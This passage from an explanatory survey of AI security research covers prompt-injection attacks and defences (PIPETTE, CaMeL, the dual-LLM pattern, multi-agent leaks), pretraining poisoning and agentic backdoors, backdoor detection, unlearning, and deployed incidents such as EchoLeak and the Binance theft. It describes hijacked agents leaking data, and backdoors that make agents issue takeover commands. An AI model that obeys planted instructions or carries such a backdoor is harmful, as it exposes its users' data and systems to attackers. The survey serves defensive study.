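In adversarial training for agents, a developer uses a program to generate prompt injections, then trains the agent on those that work. In one case, He and colleagues found that more successful attacks did not provide better training.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test of two attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. Zorz and colleagues trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had encountered. The strongest of these hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks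 in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

These percentages represent 19 and 11 of the 40 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. But the larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four set-ups that He and colleagues tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because they had been picked from those in which simple attacks already worked on the unprotected model.

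He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it gets more reward by reusing that trick than by looking for another. Both generators had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so rephrasing the same trick could satisfy them. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist it but may remain vulnerable to others.

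Their own system, PIPETTE, breaks successful attacks into recurring components and gives the attack generator an extra reward for attacks those components don't explain. It also trains the agent by correcting the particular words in its reasoning and actions that the planted instructions caused. Training that scores only the final outcome, by contrast, can teach an agent to give up whenever data looks suspicious.

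Off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before hardening. These are good results for a small model, but He and colleagues tested their own defence with two general-purpose search methods, and an attack designed to exploit PIPETTE's weaknesses might do better.

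### CaMeL: planning before reading

All the defences described so far try to make a model better at recognising attacks, and many earlier defences of this kind failed when researchers re-tested them. Willison considers even 99% detection a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. The alternative is to accept that an attack may fool the model and limit what a fooled model can do.

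The best-known system of this type is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and plans the actions without ever reading outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

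Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker has planted text in that email telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. CaMeL would handle the task like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program with three steps: fetch the latest email, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send the reminder to that address.
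2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a label recording where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email. It cannot forward the inbox, because it has no tools and the interpreter accepts only an email address from it. The planted text can still trick it into returning the stranger's address instead of Bob's.
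4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email. Before sending the reminder, it checks a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. The stranger is not on the list, so it blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

The dual-LLM pattern alone would stop the attack in step 3 from forwarding the inbox, but the reminder would still go to the wrong person. That is a nuisance with a reminder but could be a serious leak with a contract. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the labels and policies as CaMeL's answer to this weakness. The policies are short programs that check each action and the labels on its inputs, then allow or deny it. The decision doesn't involve a language model that planted text could manipulate.

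### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is that outside text cannot add an action to the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this for the dual-LLM design. In that design, an injection can only make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. If the plan contains a choice, such as "reply if the message is urgent", planted text may influence which option the agent takes, but both options come from the privileged model. CaMeL also guarantees that every action complies with the policies.

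Neither guarantee ensures that the agent's answers are true. If a user asks for a summary of an email, text planted in the email can lead the quarantined model to write a false one even when the agent follows its plan. Whoever writes the policies also has to anticipate the harm. A policy that checks a message's recipient but not its attachment would let an attacker substitute the wrong file.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured this second problem. Its attacks tamper with the data so that the quarantined model extracts the wrong value, for example by imitating the punctuation that separates records. They don't give the agent new instructions. The table shows the attack success rates on AgentDojo.

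| Version of CaMeL | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| Two models, no labels or policies | 25.0% |
| Labels and policies | 23.1% |
| Labels and policies, strict mode | 0% |

The ordinary policies hardly helped. The strict mode also tracks information that leaks through the choices in a plan. Suppose a program sends an outsider the word "yes" if the user's private notes mention a merger, and "no" otherwise. Neither word comes from the notes, so both carry harmless labels, but the outsider learns whether the notes mention a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels which follow only the data miss such leaks. Strict tracking stopped every attack in the test, but the researchers had written precise policies for a known set of simulated tools. They warn that complete policies are much harder to write for real tools.

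CaMeL also protects one agent at a time, while many companies have begun to build systems in which a main agent delegates to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built such a system from three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants over Slack. The database agent and the main agent correctly handled the database text as untrusted data. But the main agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

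Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any system of this type is open to such an attack if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their repair applies the database programmers' solution to communication between agents, with one channel for trusted instructions and another for data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the repair. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, and the job-applicant attack shows that someone who targets the boundary between agents can still get through when each agent has its own CaMeL.

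### The cost in usefulness

The privileged model has to plan without access to the data, so it can't handle some ordinary requests. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever the boss's latest email requests, the steps are in the email, which the privileged model isn't allowed to read. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* calls this the "data requires action" failure. The paper also notes that the quarantined model sometimes lacks the context to extract the right information. Letting the quarantined model send requests for help to the privileged model would reopen a path for attacks.

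CaMeL can also reduce the share of tasks completed among those it allows, especially with weaker models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a similar design, DRIFT, with static and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo tasks. With these defences, GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, completed as few as 26.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defence. Attacks on the undefended model succeeded more than half the time.

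Better models reduce this loss of usefulness, since they are better at writing a correct program in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that the loss tended to shrink as the models got stronger, and was modest for the strongest. Unlike defences that rely on a model's judgement, restrictive designs have guarantees that don't depend on which model is used, so a developer can switch to a more capable one without having to establish again that the protection works.

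CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters in the comparison in *ToolFence* (2026), because it writes a whole program, whereas an ordinary agent only chooses its next tool.

Willison worries most about the burden on people. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users have to approve the exceptions. If the assistant asks for permission twenty times a day, a tired user will start to approve everything, including the message to the stranger. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge this problem, and write that prompt injection is not fully solved.

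### Simpler restrictive designs

Many agents do one narrow job and don't need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, including Debenedetti, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
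|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading any data | Change the content of an email, but not the recipient named in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a simple answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
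| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Make an extracted value wrong |
| Code then execute | The agent writes a full program in advance, as in CaMeL | Make a value in the program wrong |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the agent writes its reply | Affect the first step, such as a database search, but not the reply |

The recruiter from David C's example, who uses a language model to score CVs, could use the map-reduce design. A separate model would read each CV and return only a score. An applicant's hidden text could no longer affect the other candidates' scores or make the system email their details to someone. It could still raise the applicant's own score, which was the applicant's goal in the example. Restrictive designs limit how far an attack can spread, but they leave a model that judges a document vulnerable to instructions hidden in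 it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined ten applications, from a customer-service chatbot to a software engineering agent, and found at least one suitable design for each. They think general-purpose agents, which can use powerful tools on any task, are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current types of language model. The designs therefore offer the least help for these agents, which are the most popular kind.

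*CARI* (2026) lists several other research systems that enforce similar limits. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity attach security labels to data, much as CaMeL does. IsolateGPT runs each untrusted extension in its own compartment. Progent lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may use, and it withstood the one adaptive attack that Narisetty and colleagues tried.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) gives developers practical guidance on building plan-then-execute agents, but warns that the design is not a complete solution. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, concluded from their competition that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and called for designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. The 2026 tests of CaMeL and related designs ran in simulated environments, so they provide evidence of how well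 the designs work but don't measure how widely companies use them.

Users who assemble their own assistants from separate tools get little protection from these defenses, because no single developer controls the whole system. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison advises them to avoid agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out, because that combination is dangerous. An assistant that can read incoming email and send replies has all three. Removing its ability to send would prevent it from leaking the inbox, but the user would have to send every reply by hand.

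## Experiments on training data and model weights

Jailbreaks and prompt injections manipulate a finished model through what it reads, but attackers can also change the model itself. They can publish text that ends up in its training data, or retrain a copy if the developer publishes its weights (its parameters). Researchers study both kinds of attack on models they have trained or altered themselves, so they know exactly what went in. Most of these models are far smaller than the leading chatbots.

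### How many documents a poisoner needs

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text collected largely from the web. Anyone can publish on the web, so the risk of data poisoning depends on how much text an attacker would have to plant. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number. The work was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

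The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

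The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

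One person can write the 250 documents that were enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack instead required a fixed share of the training text, larger training sets would protect models by diluting the poison. At a share of 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length for the 13-billion-parameter model and about six million for a model trained on ten trillion tokens. If the required number stays constant, a larger training set helps the attacker, because the developer has to collect text from more places. Nobody has shown that the pattern continues in models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

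Two smaller sets of experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the backdoor made a partly trained model switch from English to German, and its success depended on the number of poisoned examples even as their share of the training data varied from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, a backdoor added during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples still mattered most when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

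Gibberish is a convenient test because it is harmless and easy to measure during pretraining, but it is also a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

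### A backdoor in an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later tested a more dangerous behaviour, using a backdoor meant to make an agent issue a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line.

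The backdoor survived the clean training. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. With the other kind of trigger, the rate was just 10.5% for the largest agent. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer who checked only their abilities would not have detected the backdoor.

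In single runs with the less effective kind of trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4% when the team reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500. These short documents totalled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably produced gibberish, so the 250-document result is a poor guide to what a more complicated attack needs. A success rate of 1.4% could still be enough for an attacker whose trigger reaches thousands of users. Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, so they did not test whether the number of documents needed for this behaviour stays constant as training sets grow.

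Poisoned text also has to get through the developer's selection of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to estimate how much of it remains after web crawling and filtering, and finds that public discussion pages are a feasible route into training data. Souly and colleagues cite an older estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset, roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to make the largest model produce gibberish.

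### Finding a backdoor

A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has to search an enormous number of possible inputs. But backdoors planted with poisoned text lack the cryptographic protection that makes Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors undetectable, so testers have a better chance of finding them.

In 2019 the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced TrojAI, a programme on this problem. Teams built detectors, and testers tried them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when there are similar clean models for comparison, but in large models the signal becomes too faint. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off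 suspicious behaviour. It was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, but it takes a lot of computation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.

Trigger inversion can also find triggers that nobody planted, such as grass in a model that has learned to associate it with cows. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a deliberate backdoor, but finding a trigger does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

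The highest detection scores come from an easier task, in which the researchers already know the trigger and only have to recognise when it is active. The TrojAI testers recorded the internal activity of 40 language models on prompts with and without the trigger, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Its score was the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen triggered prompt above a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The median score was 0.993. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained to act immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those that could act later.

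*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, again with known triggers. However, the internal features that revealed the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so a defender could recognise an attack without being able to stop it.

Someone who downloads a model from a stranger faces the harder task. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for such models. According to The Hacker News (2026), it extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by three signs of a backdoor. The scanner works even when the trigger is unknown, but it requires the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a chatbot they can access only over the internet.

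A detector can also be useful without finding the trigger itself, because it can show an investigator where to look. On two backdoored models made by other researchers, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced prompts on the same theme as each model's trigger, although none of them activated the backdoor.

Many detectors have had little testing. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, but on a single backdoored model. A broader comparison, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, covers several types of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

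### Removing one

A defender who knows about a backdoor may still be unable to remove it completely. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. The methods in their programme reduced the threat but could not confirm that a model was free of backdoors.

Further training on clean data has had mixed results as a remedy against backdoors. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, it slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In the largest agent that Hu and colleagues trained, the more effective backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which result is more typical.

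Hu and colleagues conclude that it is more practical to control what a compromised agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment and requiring a person's approval for risky commands. The restrictive designs against prompt injection are based on the same reasoning. This approach suits backdoors that act through tools, but it would not help with one that makes a chatbot give subtly bad advice.

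### Deleting a record and deleting a topic

Developers may also want to remove something that they put into a model themselves. Suppose that a hospital has trained a model on patient records and one patient asks it to delete theirs. There is an exact definition of success: the result should be indistinguishable from a model that never saw the record. In symbols,

$$U(A(D),D,x)\;\overset{d}{=}\;A(D\setminus\{x\})$$

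Here D is the training data, x the record, A the training method and U the deletion procedure. Training involves chance, so the equation requires both sides to produce each possible model with the same probability.

Retraining from scratch without the record meets this definition automatically. An exact method that needs less computation is to divide the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. The hospital then has to retrain only the model whose data included the record, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. Large language models are too expensive to retrain for every request, and splitting their data would leave each model with much less to learn from, so their developers usually settle for approximations, although they still know what they are trying to approximate.

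A topic such as biological weapons has no exact definition, because nobody can list everything that belongs to it. Relevant facts are scattered through textbooks, news stories and research papers, most of which have innocent uses. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing any knowledge of it. A developer who removed all text that might help a model with the topic would also remove much of the biology in its training data.

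Researchers therefore usually define success by a test score. The standard test is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model can thus do well on the test without the knowledge, and it can also do badly despite having it.

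### Knowledge that came back

Experiments in 2024 showed that unlearning often left the knowledge in place. Łucki and colleagues attacked models treated with RMU, a leading method that disrupts a model's internal activity on the unwanted topic. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that training on ten examples unrelated to the topic restored most of the hazardous ability. Another attack altered only the model's internal activity, leaving the parameters unchanged, and brought the WMDP-Bio score back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites Łucki and colleagues among several groups who found that small or barely related datasets can reverse unlearning.

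Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the model must still have had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger made the same point in 2024 with a different test. They had a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them and asked about the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that leading unlearning methods allowed more than 88% of the knowledge to return in this test. Retraining on some of the facts should not have restored the others if the model had really lost them.

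Some newer unlearning methods do better in their developers' own tests. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes one for models that process images and text. Retraining on a fifth of the deleted visual data raised accuracy on the forgotten material only from 29.3% to 30.6%. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a more demanding test, which retrains both the treated model and a model that never saw the deleted data, then measures how quickly each can reproduce that data. With the best version of the method, the treated model's speed was close to that of the model that had never seen the data.

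These results are promising, but none comes from an outsider trying to break the method, and the record of published defences is a reason to wait for such tests. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that neither its own method nor the earlier ones it tested withstood further training. It also found a partial remedy for companies that keep control of their models. If a customer's fine-tuning restores the removed knowledge, the company can repeat the unlearning step with little compute before anyone uses the fine-tuned model.

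### Training a model to resist retraining

The developer of an open-weight model has no second chance. Anyone can download the model and retrain it in private.

In tamper-resistant training, developers try to prepare a model, before releasing it, for attackers who retrain it to be harmful. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen methods into two groups. Most are meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. One of these, TAR, simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the model so that it still refuses harmful requests afterwards. The rest are meant to make the model self-destruct, so that an attacker who trains it to be harmful also ruins its general abilities.

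Qi and colleagues retested TAR and another method, RepNoise, in 2024. According to Zloczower and colleagues, small changes to the attack overturned the original tests' conclusions, and sometimes a different random starting point was enough.

Zloczower and colleagues made an even simpler change by letting the attacker train for longer. They applied six defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and ran three versions of the attack on each defended model, for 72 runs in all. They graded the answers from 0 (useless for the harmful request) to 1 (fully useful). In every run, the score was higher after the attack than at release, by 0.372 on average. In the strongest attack on Llama 3.1, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

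One defence, VAA, kept the score below 0.07 throughout on one of the four models, Zephyr. But the defended Zephyr answered only 42.5% of general questions correctly at release, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary version. On another model, VAA let the attacker gain some harmful ability, while general accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%. That is a partial success for the defender, since the attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because earlier tests had found that it also made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated areas.

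Attackers may not need to retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that TAR and a self-destruct method called SEAM assume that harmful abilities have to be introduced by fine-tuning. It found both vulnerable to simple attacks that work without fine-tuning.

Researchers have tested defences against different attacks and scored them in different ways, so it is hard to say which is best. *TamperBench* (2026) was built to fix this and compares 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine attacks. A 2026 review, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes users can make to a downloaded model.

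### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats before training began, to test the idea that a model cannot be made to recall what it never learned. Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list. In the more selective version, a small language model then checked the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones. The stricter version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

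The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text and attacked them. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

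The 305 million tokens are a small amount of data, equal to less than 0.06% of the text in the models' original training, and the attack took about 17 hours on two leading chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only fairly harmless material. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much data a real attacker would need.

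Filtering cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself, although if they are that easy to find, the model may not add much to what a person could do with a search engine. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

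Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Removing toxic text from the training data doesn't reliably make models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being abusive, or agreeing to a harmful request, doesn't require precise knowledge. They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to confuse an attacker's model further. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores.

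### Follow-ups in 2026

The main follow-ups used smaller models, and no published test of filtering appears to have used a language model with more than 6.9 billion parameters. The best evidence about scale comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical content from the training data as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. If an article about farming contains two sentences on a disease, token removal hides only those sentences and lets the model learn from the rest.

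Both methods worked better on larger models. The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

Filtering was less impressive at resisting retraining. In the largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues had found that document filtering had more than a tenfold advantage over other methods. The studies used different subjects, filters and unlearning methods, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Larger models also needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to undo any of these defences.

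In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model on filtered text and, during pretraining, regularly trained the model to become worse at predicting medical text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone.

| Approach | Largest model tested | Resistance to retraining | Cost in other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tamper-resistant methods (Zloczower and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs | Large in the one case that held |
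| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Held up through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | None observed in unrelated subjects |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | 13 times as many tokens as RMU | Slight loss in biology |
| Filtering with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | Over 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone | Some, with a better trade-off in larger models |

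Developers already filter training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the safeguard of choice for biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. Several developers of leading chatbots also mention filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained exactly what they removed or how they checked the result.

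Tests of how open-weight models respond to hostile retraining are even rarer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported running such tests before release.

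## What happens in deployed systems

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in experiments, contests or commissioned tests. Products in daily use have the same weaknesses, but the public evidence is patchier. It consists mainly of flaws that researchers found and reported, a few real attacks, and detection counts from companies that sell protection.

News reports about "AI attacks" often mix two different problems. In an attack on an AI system, somebody makes the system misbehave, for example by planting text in an email that it will read. In an attack carried out with AI's help, a criminal uses a model that works normally, and the victim may not use AI at all. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that one developer used AI to write VoidLink, an 88,000-line program for controlling hacked computers, in under a week. VoidLink is an example of the second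 problem, so it is evidence about misuse but not about how easily an attacker can hijack somebody else's agent.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending the employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the employee did not have to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions hidden in the email. Its reply contained a link to an outside server with confidential details in the address, and the employee's software contacted that server automatically.

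Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links and a list of approved sites for loading images. Aim Labs bypassed all three with one email.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory in June. The company knew of no attacks on customers that had used the flaw. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

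The repair closed one route for data to leak out of Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. It also began with an email, but the user had to click a link. Amazon fixed a similar leak in its business assistant by no longer displaying links, which removes a useful feature but works whether or not the model detects an attack.

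### Four attacks in ten days

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) traces all four to people giving a model their email, calendar and stored memories along with the power to act. One attack poisoned an agent's memory. Such an agent keeps notes between conversations, so a planted note can affect tasks long after the agent has read the text that planted it.

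The company Manifold Security demonstrated an attack on Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside a web browser. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks a button, but it did not check whether the click was real. Any other browser extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, rising to critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. Unlike prompt injection, this is an ordinary programming mistake that programmers can fix by checking where the click came from.

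Coding agents are attractive targets because they run commands on a developer's computer. In a test from the same month, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, tried to fix an error in a software project and gave the attackers remote control of the machine (Udinmwen, 2026, *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*). The attackers had stored the malicious code elsewhere on the internet, so a scan of the project's files would not have found it.

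Some agents also work unattended on public software projects, where anyone can submit text. In December 2025, the security company Aikido showed that instructions in a bug report could make an agent in Google's Gemini CLI project reveal the project's access keys. Google fixed this within four days, according to SmarterArticles. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a real attacker got malware into the next release of Cline, another coding agent, by filing a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub.

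### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The intrusion lasted months. The main elements of the company's account are a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the AI tools helped the thieves reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets.

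*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance then rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October.

Commentators differ on how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees' "vibe coding", or letting AI write software with little checking. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert describes the company's AI tools as one part of the hack and also points to the danger of fake interviews and to failures in workplace AI security.

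Both accounts treat Binance's own use of AI as a weakness, but the theft might have succeeded without it. The thieves had also deceived at least one person and tampered with a tool that developers trusted, so they might have reached the engineers' devices another way, perhaps more slowly. The public accounts are not enough to determine this, and they rely on Binance, which has an interest in where the blame falls. It is reasonable to say that a hijacked AI tool contributed to the theft, but not to attribute the whole $6.3 billion loss to an AI vulnerability.

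### Zero per cent and 80 per cent

A disagreement over Claude Code in August 2026 showed how much two good-faith measurements of the same product can differ. Claude Code used to ask the user before taking most risky actions. In Auto Mode, a second model reviews each action instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August.

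Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a good reason for the change: people are poor reviewers. Users approved 97% of permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

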